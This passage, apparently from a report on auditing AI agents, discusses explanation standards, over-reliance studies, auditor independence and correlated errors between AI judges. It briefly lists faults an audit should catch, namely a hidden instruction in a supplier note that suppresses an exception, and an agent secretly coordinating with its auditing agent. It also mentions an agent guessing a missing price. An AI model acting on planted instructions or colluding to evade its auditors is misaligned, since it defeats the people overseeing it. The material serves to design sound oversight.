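For example, a supplier called Brandt bills 120 boxes on invoice 7015. The agent flags the invoice because the goods receipt shows only 100. The other 20 boxes arrived a day later and were recorded on a second receipt, which the agent never looked up. The clerk should catch this error. If the clerk doesn't, Brandt has to contest the refusal to pay. If Brandt stops delivering over the unpaid bill and a production line stands idle, an investigator will have to reconstruct how the company lost the money.

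| Reader | Cause | Process | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 120 boxes billed, 100 received, with links to both documents | Which receipts the agent looked up | Whether to release the invoice, reject it or call the warehouse |
| Supplier | The same mismatch, with the delivery date | Whether a person has looked at the case | What proof to send, to whom and by when |
| Investigator | The cause of each action, confirmed by rerunning the agent | The whole trace, with versions, stored notes and approvals | Which other invoices the same fault affected |

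No single text can serve the clerk, the investigator and the supplier. The clerk has about two minutes, while the investigator may have weeks. The supplier can't see other suppliers' records, and the manufacturer has good reason to withhold some details from it, because a fraudster who learns exactly how large a mismatch the agent tolerates can stay just below that limit.

The auditor also needs a different test for each kind of reader. For clerks, the auditor could measure the share of the agent's errors they catch. For suppliers the agent wrongly refused, the auditor could measure how often they send the document that gets the decision reversed. For investigators, the auditor could have two people work separately on the same loss, then compare the causes they identify and record how long they take.

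### Transparency levels in IEEE 7001

One published standard already treats transparency as something that varies by audience. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft, which they helped write for the engineering association IEEE. It covers users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A system gets a separate score from 0 to 5 for each group. In abbreviated form, the draft levels for robots were:

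| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and movements |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
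| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if …?" | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

Each level for investigators builds on the one before it, but a designer can offer users level 2 without level 1. The final standard, published as 7001-2021 (IEEE, 2022), keeps five levels for each group, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

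The invoice agent explains each action to the clerk, so it would probably reach level 3 for users. Brandt is harder to place because a supplier isn't a user of the agent. The nearest group is the wider public. The draft levels for that group begin with the machine identifying itself as a machine, then add warnings and information about the data it collects. The software firm could provide all of that without giving Brandt a reason for the refusal. Raza and colleagues' list of audiences is better here because it includes affected third parties.

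The more serious limitation for an auditor is that the levels only require an assessor to check that a feature is demonstrably present, and a system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group. The standard defines transparency as honest and meaningful to its audience, so a "why" button that gave false answers wouldn't comply, but the assessor doesn't have to watch anyone use the button. Winfield and colleagues list over-confidence among the unsolved problems, citing a study in which explanations made people trust a model too much.

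### Which measures are opinions

Hoffman and colleagues set out six things to measure, some about what people think of an explanation and others about what people can do with it.

| Measure | How an auditor gets it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Goodness | Independent experts complete a checklist on qualities such as clarity and precision | Expert opinion |
| Satisfaction | Users rate statements, for example that the explanation has enough detail | User opinion |
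| Mental model | Users predict what the agent will do, or find planted mistakes in an explanation | Performance |
| Curiosity | Users tick their reasons for asking for an explanation | Self-report |
| Trust | Users say, several times during the study, whether they trust the outputs | User opinion |
| Joint performance | The auditor counts how often user and agent together get the right result, and how fast | Performance |

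The auditor can measure trust by asking users whether they would follow the agent's advice and by watching whether they do. Curiosity is a poor measure of an explanation's quality, but it can show where explanations are missing. If many clerks tick that an action surprised them, the software firm knows which actions to explain better. The auditor should also count the agent's own accuracy as part of performance. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) points out that a system built to explain itself might be less capable than one that isn't.

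Companies like satisfaction surveys because they are cheap. Hoffman and colleagues hypothesised that satisfying explanations would give users a better mental model, and so better performance. They tested their satisfaction scale on eight volunteers, who gave good explanations an average of 42.75 points and bad ones 30. The bad ones were sparse and contained irrelevant details and errors. Users find it harder to recognise a bad explanation that is fluent and true but uninformative.

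*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested explanations of this kind, which psychologists call placebic. The study asked 189 people to choose the best age for hypothetical Americans to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. After each of ten practice cases, a third of the participants read a real reason, for instance that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another third read a placebic explanation, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The rest got no explanation. Everyone then did ten more cases without help.

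People who read real explanations were off by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for those who read empty explanations and 2.87 for those who got none. The difference between real and empty explanations was statistically significant. The difference between real explanations and none was significant for the bonuses people earned but not for error size. Yet the two groups that got explanations were about equally satisfied with the agent, within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale.

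Among those 126 people, the correlation between satisfaction with the agent and error was −0.07, so satisfaction accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in error. Ratings of how much the explanations had helped were more strongly correlated with error, at −0.32, and accounted for about 10 percent of the variation. Even these ratings may not help an auditor much, because people who did well tended to rate the explanations highly whichever kind they had received.

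Most earlier experiments had similar results. Shymanski and colleagues cite one in which empty explanations raised trust in a food recommender as much as real ones, and another in which empty explanations made people agree with a classifier more often. In a third, on image classification, people's confidence did differ between meaningful and meaningless heatmaps, perhaps because people can more easily see that a highlighted patch of a picture is irrelevant.

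A software firm that surveys its customers to choose between two explanations can end up with the one that helps them notice fewer errors. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, had people judge whether plates of food were high in fat, with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong a quarter of the time. The AI explained its advice either by showing four similar plates or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. People noticed more of the AI's errors when they saw similar plates, but they preferred the lists of ingredients and trusted them more.

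### Designing the study

An auditor who wants to know whether clerks can catch the invoice agent's errors could run the following study.

1. **Recruit real users.** These are finance clerks who handle invoices, from several companies if the manufacturer has too few. The software firm's engineers would do better than clerks because they know how the agent fails.
2. **Include cases where the agent is wrong.** The auditor draws decisions from past invoices with known outcomes and makes sure that enough of them are errors, such as the double payment on 4471-A. In a study with no errors, a clerk who accepts everything gets full marks. But a high proportion of errors makes people more suspicious than they would be at work, so the auditor doesn't reveal the proportion and reports right and wrong decisions separately.
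3. **Randomise the explanations.** A random draw gives each clerk the agent's real explanations, empty ones of the same length, or none. If real explanations do no better than empty ones, their content isn't helping.
4. **Have the clerks do the job.** They accept, correct or query each decision in the two minutes they would normally have. The auditor can also ask them to predict what the agent will do with a new invoice.
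5. **Fix the pass mark and the analysis in advance.** Otherwise the software firm can look through the results for a measure on which its explanations did well.

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give the prediction task in step 4. Buçinca and colleagues also ran their food study with 183 people who predicted the AI's answer instead of judging the food themselves. These people preferred and trusted the similar plates, the opposite of the result when people made real decisions. This is probably because prediction forces people to study the explanation, which they may ignore when they have a decision to make. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, accept that prediction results may not carry over to decisions but treat prediction as a minimum requirement, since explanations that don't help people predict an AI are unlikely to help them work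 with it. An auditor could decide whether the agent passes from how many errors clerks catch, and use the prediction task to find out why they miss the others.

The pass mark is a policy decision and can't be derived from the data. Hoffman and colleagues write that "metrics come from policy" and give the example of a surgeon with a 90 percent success rate, which would be alarmingly low for carpal tunnel operations but extraordinarily high for spinal ones. For the invoice agent, the manufacturer might decide, based on what each kind of mistake costs, that clerks must catch at least 75 percent of errors and query no more than 10 percent of correct decisions.

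### How many people the study needs

Suppose clerks without explanations catch 60 percent of errors, and the auditor wants to be able to detect an improvement to 75 percent. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference that isn't there to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. With p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.75:

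n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.1875) / 0.0225 ≈ 149

The study therefore needs about 150 people per group, or 450 for all three. To tell 60 from 65 percent, it would need nearly 1,500 per group.

This assumes that each clerk judges one wrong decision. If each judges ten, the auditor needs fewer clerks, though not ten times fewer, because a careful clerk tends to be careful every time. If the correlation between a clerk's answers is 0.2, the correction used earlier for repeated runs gives a divisor of 2.8. The auditor then needs about 417 answers, or 42 clerks, per group.

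Baer and colleagues' study is a good model for planning such a test. They recruited 200 people, about 50 for each of four groups, and registered their hypotheses, sample size and analysis beforehand. Participants saw a wavy line with a heatmap that supposedly showed which part of the line a simulated AI had used to classify it. The heatmap was 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent correct, depending on their group. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 new lines, where guessing would score 50 percent.

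| Correctness of the explanation | Average prediction accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 69.0 percent |
| 85 percent | 62.5 percent |
| 70 percent | 54.4 percent |
| 55 percent | 52.5 percent |

The team had decided that a drop in accuracy of 10 percentage points would matter. They tested whether accuracy had fallen and whether they could rule out a drop that large. For the 85 percent group, they could neither show that accuracy had fallen nor rule out a 10-point drop. An auditor who ran only the first test would report no significant difference, and the software firm would probably cite this as proof that slightly wrong explanations are harmless.

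The results also show that faithfulness isn't enough. Even with completely correct heatmaps, many people did little better than chance, and only 14 of 51 could say what pattern the AI used. People's ratings of the explanations were related to their accuracy in this group of 51, but not when the explanations were partly wrong, which is when an auditor most needs a warning.

### When accuracy rises and clerks catch fewer errors

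People rely on an agent appropriately when they accept its correct outputs and reject its wrong ones. Accepting wrong outputs is over-reliance, and rejecting correct ones is under-reliance. A single accuracy figure combines both errors, so it can hide a serious problem with either.

Suppose a clerk reviews 1,000 of the agent's decisions, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. Adding explanations makes the clerk more willing to accept both kinds:

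| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions accepted, out of 900 | 720 (80%) | 810 (90%) |
| Wrong decisions caught, out of 100 | 60 (60%) | 40 (40%) |
| Correct results, out of 1,000 | 780 (78%) | 850 (85%) |
| Errors that get through | 40 | 60 |

Overall accuracy rises from 78 to 85 percent, which the software firm could truthfully advertise. But the clerk is there to catch errors, and 50 percent more errors now get through.

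To see why this happens, let a be the share of the agent's decisions that are right, r the share of right decisions the clerk accepts, and w the share of wrong ones the clerk accepts. Then

accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

With a = 0.9, a change in r affects overall accuracy nine times as much as the same change in w. If the explanations had persuaded the clerk to accept every wrong decision, accuracy would still have risen from 78 to 81 percent. A clerk who approves everything without reading it scores 90 percent, which is higher than either column in the table. Overall accuracy is therefore a weaker measure of whether anyone is checking the agent when the agent is more accurate.

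With the explanations, the clerk makes 90 fewer needless queries but lets 20 more errors through, so the manufacturer gains only if an error costs less than 4.5 times as much as a query. A needless query may take ten minutes of a clerk's time, while a double payment can cost thousands of euros. The study therefore needs separate pass marks for right and wrong decisions. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) makes the general point that an explanation should raise trust only where it is justified, but here acceptance rose by 10 points for right decisions and by 20 for wrong ones.

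These numbers are invented, but experiments have found the same pattern. Baer and colleagues cite studies in which explanations made people follow an AI more, whether or not it was correct. Buçinca and colleagues describe an experiment in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much with misleading explanations as with truthful ones that revealed the bias. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments, which found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone.

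Over-reliance is also harder to count when an answer can be partly right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) raises this problem for language models in general. A participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study asked an agent for all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, noticed that it had found five of the six, and decided that was good enough. It isn't clear whether that was over-reliance or a sensible use of time. Payments are easier to judge because the bank and warehouse records usually show what the right answer was.

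### How well people check agents

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74 percent of which relied mainly on human evaluation. The newest experiments suggest that human evaluation is a weak safeguard against errors that aren't obvious.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent fault that the checks missed. The instructions warned everyone that passing the checks didn't prove the code was correct.

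Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with a recorded outcome, or 39 percent. When they missed a fault and rated their confidence, they gave 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases, so asking people whether they were sure would not have identified the bad code. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants caught the fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. But finding and fixing a fault takes time, so this doesn't prove that slower checking would catch more.

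Programming skill helped people resolve the silent faults. Beginners resolved 17 percent of them and advanced programmers 57 percent, although those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. An auditor of the invoice agent would therefore want to know how well the clerks understand purchasing, and shouldn't assume that months of using the agent have made them good at checking it.

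Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues looked more directly at how an agent presents its work. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, participants asked it how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and guessed it, and only half of those participants noticed.

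The second study tested three kinds of summary of the agent's work. People recognised 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps, 52 percent with a text that linked to evidence, and 65 percent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the ranking is only suggestive. The participants' reasons are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. The agent had chosen sensible steps but carried one out badly, and a summary of the steps couldn't show the mistake. The invoice agent's summary, "looked up order and receipt, compared amounts, paid", has the same weakness.

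### Whether better design or training helps

Defenders of explanations can reply that these experiments tested poor displays and untrained people, and limited evidence supports this. If they are right, an auditor who finds over-reliance should recommend redesigning the display or training the clerks rather than giving up on human checking.

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the full trace, linked each requirement to the evidence, and had 12 new people judge answers with the old and new displays. Half of the answers were wrong. People who found an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy rose from 73 to 77 percent, too small a change to mean much. However, when people wrongly accepted an answer, their confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the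 old one.

The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The redesign saved them time, but it improved their accuracy only because they rejected two fewer right answers.

The green ticks in the display may have contributed. Each tick marked a requirement as met, but the researchers set the ticks from the agent's own account, even where that account was false. The invoice agent's display could avoid this by basing its ticks on the gate's checks.

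Another design makes people think before they see the agent's answer. Buçinca and colleagues describe an experiment in which people did best when they first had to make a preliminary decision themselves, but note that such techniques don't always work. The drawback is the extra work. If clerks had to match all 10,000 invoices themselves, the manufacturer would have no use for the agent, so it would have to save this method for large payments or a random sample.

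The evidence for training is a little more encouraging. After participants had finished their first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed them how their solutions had performed. Participants resolved 28 percent of silent faults before this feedback and 51 percent afterwards. The study had no control group without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the tasks and the software. Participants' confidence hardly changed, which suggests that they got better at checking but not at knowing when they had failed.

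A single visible failure may keep people alert only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These are small numbers from a few people, but they fit what participants said in earlier interviews, that a failure makes them pay attention again and repeated success makes them stop checking. The invoice agent may handle dozens of invoices correctly between errors, so a reviewer may have stopped checking by the time the next error appears.

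An annual training day is therefore unlikely to be enough. The manufacturer could instead slip a few decisions with known errors into the clerks' queue every week, stop those decisions before any money moves, and tell each clerk straight away which errors they missed. The results would also give the auditor a continuing measure of how many errors the clerks catch in real work. If the clerks still catch only 40 percent, the manufacturer can't count on them to prevent double payments, however clear the explanations are, and needs a control that doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

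## How independent the auditor is

The tests described so far are useful only if the auditor tries to find faults and reports them. An auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason not to. Even an honest auditor may overlook the same faults the agent does, especially if the auditor's tools run on the same model as the agent.

### Who pays the auditor

In most audit markets, a company chooses and pays its own auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat used this system for the yearly pollution audits it had required of its dirtier factories since 1996. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the audit of a typical textile plant should have cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

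Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants over two years. A random half of the plants continued as before. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, called back-checks.
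- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more.

Near the end, the colleges also did back-checks at plants under the old system, which allowed a direct comparison:

| Readings above the legal limit | Plant hires the auditor | Random auditor, central fund |
|---|---|---|
| According to back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| According to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |

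Auditors reported about 35 percent as many violations as the back-checks found under the old system, and 86 percent as many under the new one. False reports that a reading was within the limit fell by 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were more truthful at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly the worst polluters. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of its responses to readings above ten times the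 limit, but in under 10 percent of those to readings just above the limit.

In January 2015, Gujarat's regulator introduced random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks for its audits, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that supported the research.

### What carries over to AI

A software firm that picks its own auditor has the same reason as a factory to prefer a lenient one, and a similar reform could work for ordinary commercial agents. Companies that buy invoice agents could pay into a fund, which would assign an auditor at random from a list of qualified firms. A second auditor would repeat a random fifth of the checks. If the first auditor falsified ten checks, there would be only an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰) that none of them would be repeated.

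Back-checks work for pollution because two laboratories that sample the same chimney should get similar results. Comparing an agent's payments with a bank statement is also easy to repeat. But two competent auditors could honestly disagree about whether a model might try to undermine human control, because there is no settled way to measure that risk. A back-check would then reveal the disagreement but not which auditor was wrong.

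Random assignment also needs enough interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, whereas Brundage and colleagues count the shortage of qualified auditors among the most urgent problems in auditing frontier AI. Auditors need time to learn a complicated system, so Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments in such fields might last longer than a year. An honest audit may not make the agent any safer if no regulator or customer acts on the report.

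It is also unclear which of the four changes mattered most, because Duflo and colleagues tested them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. A higher fee alone would probably have done little, since an auditor could have kept the extra money and still skipped the measurements.

An auditor can depend on a company without taking its money. METR took no payment for its assessment inside Anthropic, but it had access only because Anthropic allowed it. Paying auditors from a central fund wouldn't remove this dependence unless they also had a right of access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and observe a cooling-off period before moving between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on alternatives to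 payment by the audited company. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

### When the auditor has the agent's blind spots

An auditor's AI model can make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose an invoice agent receives 200 repeated bills each month, and the agent and the auditor's model each fail to recognise 10 percent of them, or 20 bills. Both would miss about two of the same bills if their mistakes were independent, and all 20 if their mistakes were identical.

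Most real cases lie somewhere between. Let p be the chance that each one misses a fault, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always miss the same faults. Then

chance that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The p² term is the chance that both miss a fault if their misses are independent, and the rest of the formula is the extra overlap. With p = 0.10 and ρ = 0.5, both miss 5.5 percent, or 11 of the 200 bills. An auditor can also use the formula in reverse to estimate ρ, by planting 200 repeated bills and counting how many get past both. Ordinary logs aren't enough for this, because the auditor has to know where the faults are.

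Adding more auditors with the same blind spots helps surprisingly little. If n auditors have a correlation of ρ with each other, they provide about as much information as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This is the same correction as for repeated test runs on one invoice. With ρ = 0.5, three auditors count as 1.5 independent ones and ten count as 1.8. Adding more never raises the count above two.

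Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine AI models from seven developers. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth

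9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 independent judges

All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent expected from independent judges. The majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of pairs, and the best single model on 71.8 percent.

Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some answers counted as errors may be reasonable. Ambiguity isn't the whole explanation, because the panel was worth only 2.67 judges on pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed, and 1.99 on a different task with definite right answers.

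Using a model from another developer is a sensible precaution, but it may not help much. In Kohli's panel, two models from the same developer had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different developers. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Models with the same developer or architecture agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

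### Separately written programs

Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority answer. This approach is much safer than a single program if the versions fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested that assumption with 27 students at two universities. The students each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and were told not to discuss the work with each other.

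Every program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the rest succeeded on more than 99 percent of the tests. But Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They actually did so on 1,255, and on some inputs eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people tend to make the same mistakes in the hard parts of a problem even when they work alone.

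Programs written by coding agents also fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Shape of Code describes a June 2026 replication by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus that used the original specification and agents from five vendors. The Python programs had 424 joint failures, compared with 57 expected under independence. The Pascal and Rust programs had more than 420 in each language, compared with six expected in each.

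All the programs in these experiments came from one specification, which may have caused some of the shared mistakes. An auditor who relies on the same specification as the agent can repeat its mistakes even without using AI. For example, an auditor who wrote a separate program to check payments against the software firm's faulty rule about invoice numbers would pass the second payment on 4471-A, just as the agent did.

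### The beta factor

Reliability engineers describe this overlap with the beta factor, β, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its backup. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply it to an agent and an auditor that share parts such as a model or a set of tools. In their model, a shared part makes both miss a fault with probability γ. Otherwise, each misses it independently with probability q:

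p = γ + (1 − γ)q

β = γ / p

If k auditors all share that part with the agent, the chance that every one of them misses the fault is

γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

As k grows, the last term goes to zero but γ remains. With p = 0.10 and β = 0.46, even a hundred such auditors would miss 4.6 percent of faults, whereas the agent and one fully independent auditor would both miss only 1 percent. Ghanem and Al-Bander take the β of 0.46 from Kohli's panel. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 puts β between 0.005 and 0.05 for electronic backups of diverse design.

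That floor of 4.6 percent may be too high. Auditors' misses can also be correlated because some cases are harder than others, and then each new auditor has some chance of catching even a hard case. Ghanem and Al-Bander show that the two explanations can give the same result for two reviewers but very different results for nine. All nine miss 4.64 percent of faults if a shared part causes the correlation, and 0.94 percent if difficulty causes it.

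Kohli's results allow a rough check of the shared-part model. Given the panel's average error rate of 32.5 percent and its correlation of 0.391, the model predicts that all nine judges would be wrong on about 158 of the 1,000 pairs, but they were all wrong on only 51. A large panel can therefore be more useful than the model implies, provided that a person examines every disagreement. On Kohli's task, that person would have had to read 681 of the 1,000 pairs and would still have missed the 29 on which all nine judges gave the same wrong answer.

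### A grade for independence

In September 2026, Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed that every audit of an agent report three grades from 0 to 3. One is for the evidence, based on who could have altered the records. The other two are for control of the auditor and for the technology it shares with the agent:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model version, prompts, tools, safety filters and hosting |
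| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, safety filters or hosting, but not the model version |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays | At most a cloud provider |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No trained component, and the auditor gets its data by a separate route |

If a developer won't disclose which model it uses, the grade for shared technology can't exceed 1. The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades, because a company that wants an undeserved pass needs only one weakness to exploit. A regulator's own auditor would get 0 overall if it ran the agent's model on the agent's account of itself.

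Ghanem and Al-Bander work through three audits of an agent that matches invoices. The grades in brackets are for control, shared technology and evidence, in that order.

- **Audit A (0, 0, 0):** The agent writes a monthly report on its own exceptions.
- **Audit B (1, 0, 1):** The company's internal audit team has a second agent, built on the same model family and tools, repeat the matching from the provider's logs.
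- **Audit C (2, 3, 3):** An outside firm repeats the matching with another vendor's model and a fixed program, using records from attested hardware.

They then calculate how likely each audit is to find and report a fault that the agent missed:

| Fault | Audit A | Audit B | Audit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier's note contains a hidden instruction that suppresses an exception | 0% | 5.9% | 77.3% |
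| A supplier sends a duplicate invoice with new payee details | 0% | 5.9% | 90.0% |
| An operator rewrites the log afterwards | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| The agent and the auditing agent secretly coordinate | 0% | 0% | 77.3% |

Each figure is the chance that the auditor catches the fault multiplied by the chance that the auditor reports it, or zero if the records couldn't reveal the fault. For the hidden instruction, the figure is 0.099 × 0.6 = 0.059 for audit B and 0.859 × 0.9 = 0.773 for audit C.

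Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated these percentages from assumed inputs, not from real audits. Audit B's 5.9 percent could be as low as 2.0 percent or as high as 15.7 percent with other inputs they consider plausible. Audit C's 77.3 percent falls to 45.8 percent if the fixed program doesn't reduce the overlap for faults it can't check. The model also leaves out false alarms and anything the human auditors find on their own.

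Two of the model's assumptions look doubtful beside the measurements described above. The model assumes that an outside firm paid by the company it audits has a 90 percent chance of reporting a fault it has caught. Auditors in that position in Gujarat reported about 35 percent as many violations as the back-checks found. If the chance were 35 percent, audit C would report only 30 percent of hidden instructions. Raising its control grade to 3, and using Gujarat's figure of 86 percent for that grade, would bring this to 74 percent. In the original model, the same change in grade adds only 8.6 percentage points. The comparison is rough, because some auditors in Gujarat had probably never taken the readings, but it suggests that the model greatly understates how much it matters who pays the auditor.

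The model may also overstate the overlap between related models. It assumes a β of 0.90 for an auditor that uses the same model version as the agent and 0.70 for one that uses a different version. Kohli's pairs of different models from the same developer imply about 0.46 by the same conversion. At that value, audit B would report about 31 percent of hidden instructions. Kohli had only two such pairs, and they judged sentences rather than conducting audits, so the true figure for audits is still unknown.

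Audit B's zero for the rewritten log holds whatever the two numbers are, as long as the log is the auditor's only source. An auditor who also had the bank statement might notice the missing payments.

### Does the lowest grade give the right ranking?

Ghanem and Al-Bander tested their own rule on all 64 combinations of grades and found cases where it fails. In the table, the worst case is the detection rate for the fault the audit is least likely to find, which matters because an attacker can choose the fault.

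| Audit | Three grades | Overall | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team with separate technology and attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% | 55.8% |
| Proposed minimum for high-risk systems | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% | 56.9% |
| Regulator's auditor using the provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0% | 46.5% |
| Outside firm using the agent's model family | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% | 29.2% |

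The internal team has a lower overall grade than the proposed minimum for high-risk systems but does better in the worst case. The regulator's auditor has a higher overall grade than the outside firm but can't detect a rewritten log. Among pairs of combinations with different overall grades, the combination with the higher grade has a better worst case in 70.5 percent of pairs, an equal one in 24.2 percent, and a worse one in 5.4 percent.

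The rule fails because a step on one scale isn't worth the same as a step on another. A 1 for control reduces the chance that the team reports a fault, while a 1 for evidence makes some faults impossible to see. Averaging the grades would be worse. By Ghanem and Al-Bander's measure, it gives an audit too much credit in 92.2 percent of combinations, compared with 26.6 percent for taking the lowest grade. Multiplying the grades lowers that to 15.6 percent but gives too little credit more often.

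These rankings all use the same assumed inputs, so they can show that the rule is unreliable but not which real audit is best. An auditor should therefore publish all three grades, as the proposal requires, and a buyer should read them separately. Suppose an audit of the invoice agent gets 2 for control, 3 for shared technology and 1 for evidence. In the model, the worst case would stay at zero if a regulator appointed the auditor, but would rise to 77.3 percent if an outside witness held the log's digests and the agent's tool calls were signed.

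## Lessons from other safety-critical industries

Ghanem and Al-Bander had to assume most of the numbers in their model, because hardly anyone has audited agents for long enough to measure how many faults an audit catches. Other industries have decades of experience with outside checks, including several that approved products which later killed people. Five of these practices bear on agents:

| Practice | What the company submits | Who checks it | What the checker can do |
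|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft certification | Designs, safety assessments, test results | The regulator, and manufacturer's staff acting for it | Refuse to certify the design |
| Functional safety | Plans, analyses and test records | An assessor who is independent of the designers | Accept, accept with conditions or reject |
| Safety cases | An argument that the system is safe enough, with evidence | The customer or a regulator, often with an adviser | Refuse to sign it off |
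| Medical devices in the EU | Design files and quality procedures | A private firm that the manufacturer picks and pays | Refuse, suspend or withdraw a certificate |
| Inspection of auditors | The auditor's working papers | A national oversight board | Publish faults and discipline the firm |

### What the aviation regulator never heard

No US airline can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. The FAA has too few engineers to check every part, so it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the work on its behalf. Boeing paid the "authorised representatives" who judged its designs for the FAA. The FAA meant to delegate the review of familiar, low-risk designs and have its own engineers review new and safety-critical ones.

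Boeing gave the 737 MAX a program called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without any command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

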